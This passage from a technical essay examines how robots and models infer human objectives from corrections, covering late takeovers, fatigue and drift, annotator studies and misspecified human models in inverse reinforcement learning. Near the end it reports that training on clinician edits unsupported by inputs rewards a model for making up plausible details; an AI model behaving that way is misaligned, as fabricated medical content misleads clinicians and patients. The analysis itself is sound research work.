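On held-out data, the model identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on single bad actions identified 45%, with 11.4% of its predictions correct. Random guesses at the true rate of intervention scored 8.4% on both measures. Progress therefore helps predict interventions, but most of the decision to intervene remains unexplained. The researchers also describe tuning k and δ on held-out data, so the new model's figures may be slightly too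 high.

They then tested whether simulated supervisors could replace real ones in comparisons of learning algorithms. With the progress-based model, six algorithms finished in the same order as they did with people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models matched the human ranking less well. But the human ranking came from only four participants and two tasks, and two of the algorithms barely learned with human supervisors, so their order may be partly chance.

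The conclusion about stalled progress may not apply to every takeover. The paper describes the participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the result is less surprising. The simulation also contained nothing breakable, and someone who sees coffee tipping towards a laptop is unlikely to wait for a pattern of poor progress before taking over.

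People's actions after taking over were often poor. On average, they implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action from the same position, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. Still, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Corrections can therefore be useful guidance even when they aren't good examples to copy. Spencer and colleagues' method assumes that they are good examples.

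### When a late correction blames the wrong action

Suppose the robot takes ten steps per second. It first carries the cup in a straight line 40 cm from the laptop. At step 21 it turns towards the laptop, moving 3 cm closer with every step until it is 10 cm away. It stays at that distance for ten steps, then moves away at the same rate from step 41.

An attentive person takes hold of the arm at step 28, when the cup is 16 cm from the laptop. A distracted person looks up at step 41 and takes hold at step 45, when the robot is already moving away. The learner follows Spencer and colleagues in labelling the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad:

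| What the robot was doing | Labelled bad after takeover at step 28 | Labelled bad after takeover at step 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight, 40 cm away | 7 of 20 steps | 0 of 20 |
| Turning towards the laptop | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Passing at 10 cm | Not reached | 10 of 10 |
| Turning away from the laptop | Not reached | 5 of 5 |

After the prompt takeover, the learner correctly marks the turn towards the laptop as bad, but also marks some harmless steps before it as bad. After the late takeover, it marks that turn as good enough and the turn away as bad. It still learns that 10 cm is too close, but a robot that scores turns could become more likely to approach the laptop and less likely to move away from it.

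Labelling the last 25 steps instead would include the turn towards the laptop, but the learner would still count the turn away as a mistake. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps because their car planned 15 steps ahead, which was usually much longer than the driver's reaction time. They did not intend the number to allow for someone who was not watching.

The outcome of the run can add to the mistake. If the person rescues the cup and it arrives safely, a learner that credits the success to every step will reward the turn that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from whether a task succeeds. The paper's method credits the outcome only to the robot's actions after the last takeover and uses the person's actions as examples to imitate.

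Late corrections also leave out useful examples. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out that a driver who takes over just before a car hits a tree shows the car how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. While collecting data, they found that people were often late without meaning to be. Some did not react in time, and others waited to see whether the vehicle would recover by itself.

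The method assumes that a person steps in when the total penalty for recent errors exceeds a tolerance, which is higher when the person is distracted. In the cup example, the penalty for each step could be the number of centimetres by which the cup is closer than 30 cm. The attentive person would then take over when the total reaches 40, and the distracted person when it reaches 332.

The learner then compares stretches of behaviour from different runs. If one stretch led to a takeover and another did not, the learner infers that the first was worse, provided that the person was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. If the robot often turns away from the laptop in other runs and an attentive person does not take over, these comparisons suggest that the approach or the close pass is more likely than the turn to explain the late takeover.

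In simulated driving and walking tasks, this method outperformed methods that ignored delays. It requires people to report how tolerant they were, which they can do after data collection ends. Zhu and colleagues do not expect precise answers, but someone who was reading email may not know how long the cup had been near the laptop before they looked up.

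## Fatigue and drift over a session

In most of the models so far, a person corrects the robot the same way throughout a session. But someone who has already pushed the arm forty times may ignore an error they would have corrected an hour earlier. Here, fatigue means a change in how a person corrects, caused by the correcting they have already done. Drift means any such change over a session or project, whatever the cause.

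Fatigue can affect a person's muscles, attention or motivation. When their muscles tire, each centimetre of pushing takes more effort, so λ rises and their pushes get shorter. When their attention fades, they watch fewer runs and miss errors of any size, but the pushes they do make may be as long as before. When their motivation fades, they can still see and correct errors, but care less about the result. In the cost formula, caring half as much about error has the same effect as doubling both λ and K, so the person makes fewer and shorter pushes.

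### Fatigue as a rising effort cost

Suppose the fixed cost K grows from 20 to 80 over an afternoon while λ stays at 0.25. The intervention threshold then grows from 5 to 10 cm. If the robot passes at 22 cm, which is 8 cm too close, the person corrects it at the start of the afternoon but not by the end.

A learner that assumes a constant threshold of 5 cm can correctly infer from the early push, which moves the cup from 22 to 28.4 cm, that the person wants 30 cm. But when the person later leaves the cup at 22 cm, the learner concludes that they want between 17 and 27 cm. Since 30 cm is outside that range, the learner can explain the missing correction only by wrongly assuming that the person's preference has changed.

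A rising λ shortens the pushes themselves. If λ grows from 0.25 to 1, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a push that starts at 10 cm ends at 20 cm instead of 26 cm. A learner that still divides by 0.8 infers a preferred distance of 22.5 cm. Giving more weight to recent corrections makes this error worse, though it would help if the person's preferences were changing.

Experiments on grip strength support the idea that people become less willing to exert effort as they work. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) asked 36 people to choose, 216 times, between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle at 30 to 48% of their maximum force for six to ten credits. In a preliminary task, where people had to carry out only a tenth of their choices, they accepted each of these offers at least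 95% of the time. In the main task they had to carry out every choice, and they turned down more offers as the session went on, especially those that required the most force. They still succeeded in more than 96% of the squeezes they chose to do, which suggests that they weren't refusing because they had become unable to squeeze.

Müller and colleagues explain the choices with two kinds of fatigue, recoverable and unrecoverable. Both grow with effort and make people weigh effort more heavily against the reward, but only recoverable fatigue shrinks with rest during the session. This model fitted people's choices better than versions with only one kind of fatigue or none.

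Breaks can help distinguish fatigue from a change in preference. In a simplified model of the cup example, suppose each push adds 3 to K as recoverable fatigue and 1 as unrecoverable. After 15 pushes without a break, K has grown from 20 to 80. A long break removes the recoverable 45, which lowers K to 35 and the threshold to 6.6 cm. The person then starts correcting the 8 cm error again. If their preference had changed instead, a break would be unlikely to change it back.

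People's feelings seem to follow the same pattern as their choices. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics*, Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with about 40 people each, who rated how hard it had been or how tired they felt after every squeeze or rest. The model with two kinds of fatigue described both kinds of rating, although one of the three datasets came partly from the earlier study. Participants in all these studies squeezed at a third to a half of their full strength, often several times a minute. Someone who nudges a robot arm a few times an hour will tire more slowly, and may get bored long before their arm hurts.

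### Other reasons for fewer corrections

Corrections can also become rarer because the robot has improved, or because the person has grown used to its faults or changed their mind about what they want. To find out which, a designer could make the robot pass at 22 cm again late in the session and once more after a break. The designer could also show the person paths at 22 and 30 cm and ask which is better, a question that takes almost no effort to answer.

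| Why corrections became rarer | Corrects the 8 cm error late in the session | Corrects it after a break | Prefers 30 cm to 22 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot improved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person is tired | No | Probably | Yes |
| The person got used to the fault | No | Perhaps | Probably, after seeing both |
| The person changed their mind | No | No | No |

Most evidence that feedback declines over time comes from interactive training, in which people reward or punish a learning program instead of correcting it directly. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several studies in which people gave less feedback over time, and reports that the feedback became less positive. But it also cites work in which people gave more positive feedback when they noticed the program improving.

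In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Guangliang Li and colleagues, 2020), visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a character in a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Among the 498 people in the analysis, feedback became more frequent at first and then "decreased dramatically".

Physical fatigue probably doesn't explain the decline in feedback, because people pressed keys for only fifteen minutes. The character quickly learned to run to the right, which earns most of the points, so people may have had less to teach it. But they then moved on to more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, and the character's performance fell for a while. Its improvement therefore doesn't easily account for the whole decline, and the experiment did not separate the effect of improvement from that of boredom.

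People may also give less praise on purpose. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a teaching strategy in which the trainer gradually withdraws praise for a good action as the learner adopts it, which saves the trainer effort. A learner that interprets the missing praise as disapproval could unlearn the action.

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether people cut back on feedback because they are teaching. Some participants knew that a Tetris-playing program was learning from them, while others believed they were commenting on a recording. If teaching were the reason, the first group should have cut back more, but both groups gave feedback about equally often.

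In another experiment, the program deliberately made worse moves when its trainer's feedback dwindled. If people give less feedback because the program plays well, bad moves should prompt them to give more. Across all participants, the bad moves did not significantly change how often people gave feedback. Successful trainers showed a marginal increase, but this compared groups of only 10 and 16 people. Programs that always chose the move they had learned was best also ended up playing better. Having a robot misbehave to keep its supervisor alert would therefore be risky, and the benefit is uncertain.

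### Labels over several weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on a longer task, in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. They labelled from scratch instead of correcting suggestions, but the log recorded the time of every label. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

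The researchers also looked for signs that the students were labeling without much thought. They measured the average run length, the number of times in a row a student gave the same label. It rose from 1.4 or 1.5 in a short training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the rise was clear for two of the three students. The chance of a label repeating the previous one therefore rose from about 30% to about 45%.

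Attentive students could also produce runs of this length. Given how common each label was in the finished dataset, tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6 even if the students paid perfect attention. Runs would also lengthen if the later batches contained more neutral tweets, even if the students labeled the same way throughout. A label can also depend on the item before it for reasons other than fatigue, and Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such dependence in three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. A better test would shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

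The fall in agreement also has several possible causes. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The students labelled tweets at similar times in the early batches, but in the seventh batch the average gap between the first and last student was more than 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret difficult cases similarly. The students could not see each other's labels, but they reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they may have been sitting together and talking.

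The largest drop in agreement, in the fifth batch, also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Students tired from exams may label less carefully, but this would be drift rather than fatigue because the labelling did not tire them.

Time per item was a poor warning sign. The median fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

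Working faster can be a sign of skill. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people identify attempts at social influence in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, and then in the original 30 again. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, while agreement between annotators barely changed (0.319 and 0.327). The experts among them also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence the second time (3.27 per dialogue, up from 2.28). Remembering the dialogues may have saved some time, but the annotators do not seem to have become careless.

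### Proposed and simulated effects

The results for labels so far come from real annotators, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an effect and uses illustrative numbers to show how it could influence a reward model. Raters who compare chatbot answers under distressing conditions might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from these raters, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model that fits these labels raises the comforting answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other.

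The effect on the chatbot depends on how strongly training penalises departures from its original behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.1, for example, the odds of the comforting answer more than triple. Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

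Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated a system that chooses who labels each item partly based on annotators' mood and fatigue. The simulation assumes that fatigue sets in after 50 labels, increases with every 20 more, and lowers performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. The system reduced labelling errors, which is unsurprising because the simulated annotators made more errors when they were tired or in a bad mood. The result is not evidence of when real annotators tire, or by how much.

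### What a session log can show

The number of corrections per hour depends on both the robot's errors and the person's willingness to correct them. Comparing how often the person corrects errors of the same size separates the two. If the person corrects 90% of 8 cm errors in the first hour and 40% in the last, the drop reflects less willingness to correct, not improvement in the robot.

Comparing a person's early and late corrections works best when the order of the errors is random. A robot that learns during the session makes most of its large errors early, so the person sees different errors when fresh than when tired. Designers can insert fixed test paths at random points in the session, and in annotation tasks they can shuffle the items separately for each person.

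*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, includes a check for drift. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. The examples were in random order and included 80 hidden repeats for each annotator. The annotators kept the same label for 61 and 67 of their repeats. One changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random error. The other changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it, but two changes are too few to show a trend.

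The log did show one clear change between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. Fatigue should build up gradually as someone works, so a jump between days suggests another cause, such as a stricter standard.

Random order also limits the damage from drift, because drift then affects every kind of item about equally. If the robot passes a laptop and a vase in random order, a tiring person will undercorrect both. The robot may then learn to pass too close to both, but it can still learn which one the person wants it to avoid more.

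Logs often lack the information needed to identify fatigue. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets often include timestamps, but usually not breaks, workload or what the rater had seen before. A gap between two timestamps may indicate a break, but the rater may have spent that time labelling for another project instead of resting.

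## How a wrong corrector model distorts the objective

A learner that accounts for effort multiplies each observed change by 1 + λ, so it needs the right value of λ. The table shows the distance the learner infers when the person wants to move the cup from 10 cm to 30 cm.

| | Person's λ is 0 (stops at 30 cm) | Person's λ is 0.25 (stops at 26 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes 0 | 30 cm | 26 cm |
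| Learner assumes 0.25 | 35 cm | 30 cm |

When the assumption matches the person, the learner infers the correct distance of 30 cm. The cup passes 4 cm too close if the learner ignores undercorrection, and 5 cm too far away if it compensates for undercorrection that isn't there. A designer who doesn't know whether the user will undercorrect could assume a λ of 0.12, which gives 27.9 cm for a person who undercorrects and 32.4 cm for one who doesn't.

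The larger of the two mistakes can also be easier to repair. With the fixed cost of 20 from the earlier example, the person who sees the cup pass at 26 cm leaves it there. The person who sees it pass at 35 cm has a threshold of 4.5 cm, so they push it back to 30 cm. The learner multiplies this push by 1.25 too and settles on 28.8 cm, which is closer to the target than 26 cm.

Like Wang and Fitzgerald, a learner can avoid choosing a λ by assuming only that the corrected path is better than the planned one. This assumption holds in all four cells of the table. Their point-by-point comparison makes a stronger assumption, which would fail if a push moved the cup away from a laptop but briefly over a phone.

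### Uneven effort

A single λ may not describe all of a person's corrections. Suppose the robot carries the cup 20 cm too close to the laptop and 20 cm too high above the table, and the person cares equally about both errors. The arm slides sideways easily (λ = 0.25), but a stiff joint makes it hard to press down (λ = 4). The person therefore moves the cup 16 cm away from the laptop but only 4 cm down.

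If a literal learner scores both features the same way, it infers weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for lowness. It then treats distance as four times as important as lowness, although the person's weights are both 1.

This matters when the robot has to trade one feature against the other. Imagine two routes of equal length, where route A passes 10 cm further from the laptop than route B but 15 cm higher. Counting only these differences, the scores are:

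| Weights | Distance | Lowness | Score of A minus score of B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 1 | 1 | −5 | B |
| Learned with a λ of 0.25 for both | 0.8 | 0.8 | −4 | B |
| Learned with a λ of 0.25 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +5 | A |

Uniform undercorrection mainly slows learning, unlike uneven undercorrection, which changes what the robot learns. It shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the robot still picks the right route. The cup passes too close to the laptop at first because the weight on path length has not shrunk with the others, but each further push removes 80% of the remaining error.

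Further pushes help less with the stiff joint, since each one removes only a fifth of the remaining error. With a fixed cost of 20, the threshold for height is 10 cm, and the person stops after four pushes with the cup still 8.2 cm too high.

A designer can't fix this by scaling every change by the same factor. The person made, on average across the two features, half of the change they wanted, so the designer might double every change. The learner would then move the cup 32 cm away from the laptop and 8 cm down. The average change would be right, but distance would still count four times as much as lowness.

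### A short-sighted person

Most research on wrong models of people has used demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task. Inferring an objective from such behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, and its results apply only partly to corrections. A correction starts from the robot's own path, so the same bias can point in opposite directions depending on where that path was. A corrector can also see what the robot learned and push again, which a demonstrator usually cannot do.

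*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known biases and measured how well a learner could infer their objectives. It used simulation because nobody knows a real person's objective well enough to check the learner's inference.

One example is a five-by-five grid of ice with two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4 points. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't consider rewards further away. If the near reward is worth 1 point and the far one is worth 4, a far-sighted person would make the longer trip, but the short-sighted person goes to the near reward.

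The effect on the learner is easy to calculate if the trip is treated as a single choice between the two rewards. With whole-number values there are 25 possible pairs, so the true pair starts with a probability of 4%. After the learner sees the person go to the near reward, the probability depends on its model:

| What the learner assumes | Probability of the true pair |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the person) | 4% |
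| The person considers only the near reward | 5% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational, with β at 1 | 0.4% |

A learner using the correct model infers from the choice only that the near reward is worth something. If it uses the Boltzmann model instead, it treats the choice as evidence that the near reward is the larger one, and its estimate ends up further from the truth than if it had ignored the person.

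Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly generated environments. Wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational did much more harm than the biases themselves, and could be worse than learning nothing. With the correct model of the person, most types of bias could make them more informative than a fully rational person.

In a driving simulation, drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged regardless of their objective. Given four possible objectives, a learner with the correct model typically assigned the true one a probability of about 50% for the short-sighted drivers and 25%, the same as chance, for the others.

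Undercorrection can be similarly informative. If pushing takes no effort, a person moves the cup to 30 cm whether they care a little or a lot about the error. If pushing takes effort and their λ is 0.25, they stop at 26 cm, while someone who cares twice as much stops at 27.8 cm. A learner given the distance the person wants and the effort of pushing could infer how much the person cares.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount often did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Likewise, in the cup example, when the person's λ is 0.25, assuming any value between 0 and 0.5 brings the cup closer to 30 cm than ignoring effort does. But if the person doesn't undercorrect at all, assuming any positive λ makes the result worse.

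### Assuming the wrong β

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which wrong assumptions are harmless when a learner has unlimited demonstrations. Under the stricter of their two standards, the learned objective must rank every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true objective. By this standard, the only harmless error for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is a wrong value of β, and no error is harmless for a learner that assumes perfect choices.

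*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong β only multiplies the whole reward by the true β divided by the assumed one. This is harmless here because it preserves the order of the options, as uniform undercorrection does in the choice between routes.

The looser standard requires only that the learned objective have the same best behaviour as the true one. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other, however strange their mistakes are. A person with a gain of 0.8 doesn't meet even this condition, because their most common choice is 26 cm, while their best choice, judged by the cup's path alone, is 30 cm.

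β matters much more when the learner has only a few observations. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave their learner five pieces of feedback at a time and found that overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. An overestimate makes the learner treat mistakes as deliberate choices.

A learner that assumes a low β takes longer to become confident in the wrong weight when the person is biased, but it still gets there. In the cup example, a single correction that stops at 26 cm makes the true weight of 1 about 67% as likely as a weight of 0.8 if the learner assumes a β of 1, and 14% as likely if it assumes a β of 5. If the person always stops at 26 cm, the true weight is only 2% as likely after ten corrections, even with an assumed β of 1.

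Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback. In their method, the designers give people a known objective, collect feedback on it, and choose the β that best explains that feedback. In tests on simulated demonstrators, this helped when the demonstrator was short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It made little difference when the demonstrator was an optimist who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the actual bias.

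They also tested the method on seven people, who moved through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations, which were hard to give with those controls. It made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose the type of feedback, since it could then request comparisons when demonstrations were unreliable.

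The study simulated emergency stops but did not test pushes. A stop resembles a takeover, but it reveals when the robot's behaviour became unacceptable, not what the person wanted instead. The case for separate estimates probably still applies to pushes, because people are unlikely to be equally error-prone when pushing a stiff arm and when comparing two videos. An estimate can also go out of date as the person tires or gains practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that people behave the same way throughout.

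### When a small error in the model matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of a person doesn't always lead to a nearly correct objective. This matters because no model of a person will be exactly right.

The proof by Hong and colleagues relies on a person who departs from the model only in a tiny range of actions, which happen to be the ones the learner observes. For example, someone who wants the cup at 15 cm might behave almost exactly as the model predicts, except that once in a thousand corrections they line the cup up with a pencil mark at 30 cm. If the learner receives only that correction, it infers that they want the cup at 30 cm. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the learner has to observe the few actions that depart from the model.

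They also prove a more reassuring result for models that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. To check the condition, take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against the weight. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number m. In that case:

expected squared error in the weight ≤ (2 / m) × average divergence between the person and the model

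The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices and is zero when it predicts them perfectly. The limit on the error shrinks as the model improves.

The cup example satisfies the condition. If the person's λ is 0.25, the learner assumes λ is 0, and β is 1, then m is 16 and the divergence is about 0.41. By the formula, the error in the weight is at most about 0.23, which corresponds to 4.5 cm in the robot's path. The actual error in the path is 4 cm.

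The condition can fail when the same action suits both a weak and a strong preference. A person who barely cares about the laptop might push the cup left because that route is shorter. Someone who cares a lot might also push it left, to send it all the way around the table, while someone in between might push it right. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid.

In their experiments, though, smaller errors in the model consistently went with smaller errors in the learned objective. In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position from their demonstrations. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

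Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of weights, which can be misleading. If distance from the laptop were the only feature, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would be almost identical by this measure. But a robot with the first weight would carry the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while a robot with the second would carry it straight over the keyboard.

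Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can lead to an almost unrelated objective, as measured by how the two objectives rank behaviour. Suppose an objective gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person who values each reward at 99% of what it would have been worth a step earlier, the two amounts cancel out, so nobody can tell from the person's behaviour whether these points exist. At 98%, the visit is worth 10 points. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel out at 99%, but at 98% the visit would be worth 10,000 points, which could outweigh everything else in the objective. A small error about how actions affect the world can distort the objective in a similar way.

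These worst cases depend on the learner considering objectives with such strange combinations of rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible objectives might avoid some of them. The cup robot has only a few features, and its error changes smoothly with λ. If the learner assumes λ is 0.26 instead of 0.25, the cup passes at 30.2 cm instead of 30 cm. The bound from Hong and colleagues is therefore a better guide for this kind of robot. The worst cases are more relevant to a learner that can assign a separate reward to every step.

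*Inferring Transferable Rewards* gives another kind of guarantee, which assumes that some objective close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the learned objective works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour, apart from error due to limited data. The effort of correcting the robot breaks the assumption, because the same person stops at 26 or 34 cm depending on the robot's original path, and no single preferred distance explains both.

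### What the person believes about the robot

A corrector model can also be wrong about what the person believes or knows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this in comparisons, where a person chooses between two examples of behaviour and a system trains on the choices.

In an example from Dandekar and colleagues, a car can drive straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff or take a longer route far from the edge. The cliff route is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a rater who believes the trained car will drive perfectly prefers that route. Training then teaches the cliff route to an imperfect car, which may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues show mathematically that the possible loss depends on the gap between what raters believe about the system and the beliefs that would lead to the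 best result. In an experiment, they also found that changing people's beliefs about the system changed which behaviour those people preferred.

A person who corrects a robot has usually just watched it move. Someone who thinks its grip is steady might leave a cup 15 cm away, while someone who has seen it jerk might want 30 cm. If the learner treats 15 cm as a fixed preference, it could use the same distance on a shakier arm, where the person would never have accepted it.

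### Edits based on information the model lacks

People may also know something that the learner can't observe. Suppose a person wants 30 cm for an open cup but accepts 10 cm for one with a lid, and the robot can't detect lids. If half of the cups are open, a literal learner that averages the results learns 20 cm, which is too close for every open cup. The person made no mistake, and their gain was 1 whenever they pushed.

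Doctors' edits to AI-written notes show how common this problem can be. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts medical notes from consultation audio. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. For instance, a clinician might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the consultation.

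The 45.6% estimate is uncertain. It multiplies the 57% of notes that an automatic tagger flagged by the 80% of cases that one of the researchers confirmed in a sample of 20 encounters. With such a small sample, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from under 60% to over 90%, which would put the estimate between about a third and a half. The calculation also leaves out any unsupported edits that the tagger missed.

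A literal learner assumes that a better model could have produced the edited note from the same inputs. If the corrector added a test result that was not in those inputs, the model can match the note only by guessing, so training rewards it for making up plausible details.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on public hospital records because they could not release the real edits. Three language models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The edits were simulated, but the details they added came from real clinicians.

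Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the notes. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the score for overlap in medical content rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while the accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. A designer who looked only at the overlap score would have concluded that training had worked.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to break each set of edits into individual changes and undo the ones that the notes did not support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary to be better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

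Filtering worked even though the tagger was far from perfect. For one of the models, it agreed with clinicians about whether an edit was supported in 78% of cases. It was much less reliable at separating general improvements from a clinician's personal style, agreeing with experts in only 13 of 25 cases. When the researchers also removed the edits tagged as personal, summaries from two of the models became more faithful to the notes but gained less of the clinicians' content, so some of those edits had probably been useful.

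The public records may also be incomplete. Some edits that looked unsupported could have come from hospital notes missing from the dataset, and a model with access to those notes could have learned safely from the edits.

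## Whether the bias can be told apart from the objective

Suppose a learner knows only that someone pushed the cup from 10 cm to 26 cm and let go. The person may want 26 cm, or they may want 30 cm but have stopped early, either to save effort (λ = 0.25) or because the robot's 10 cm anchored them (a = 0.2).

These are only the most plausible explanations. Any wanted distance fits the push for some gain, because the wanted distance is 10 + 16 / gain. A gain of 0.5 gives 42 cm, and a gain of 1.2 gives 23.3 cm. A gain of −2 gives 2 cm, which describes someone who wants the cup almost against the laptop but pushes it the wrong way. Seeing the same push a hundred times would not rule out any of these explanations.

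### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and therefore contains all of the person's biases. They assume the learner is already given what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

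Their argument starts from the fact that any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway. They cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the learner then does, its loss under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half of the largest loss possible.

Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest description, does not rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Every pair has to generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a program that outputs the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to output an absurd pair instead, so some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. For example, the person might want nothing and move cups out of habit,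 they might want only to make exactly the movements they make, or they might hate those movements and always do what they hate most.

The learner also can't use simplicity to tell an objective from its opposite. If it negates both the reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer. Someone who wants 30 cm and tries to get it is then described as someone who wants to avoid 30 cm but reliably acts against that wish.

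In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong explanation. They point out that a realistic account has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds about it.

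This step is the weakest, because a detailed account of someone's biases could still be the shortest program that generates their complicated behaviour. Even then, the absurd pairs would be only slightly longer, so Occam's razor would favour the realistic one only slightly, and the problem of the minus signs would remain. The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational.

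### Outside evidence and harmless errors

Designers can often justify such assumptions with evidence other than the behaviour they are trying to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call looks the same either way, but it would help to know whether she had been calculating odds or watching Bob's face, and to see what she does when she knows his cards.

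Similarly, engineers can measure how hard the robot's arm is to push and ask the person how far away the cup should be. Taking the person's word for what they want is also an assumption, but it is easier to defend than the assumption that every push is accurate.

The learner also doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity. Given that the person undercorrects with a gain of 0.8, it can send the cup past at 30 cm without determining whether effort or anchoring is responsible.

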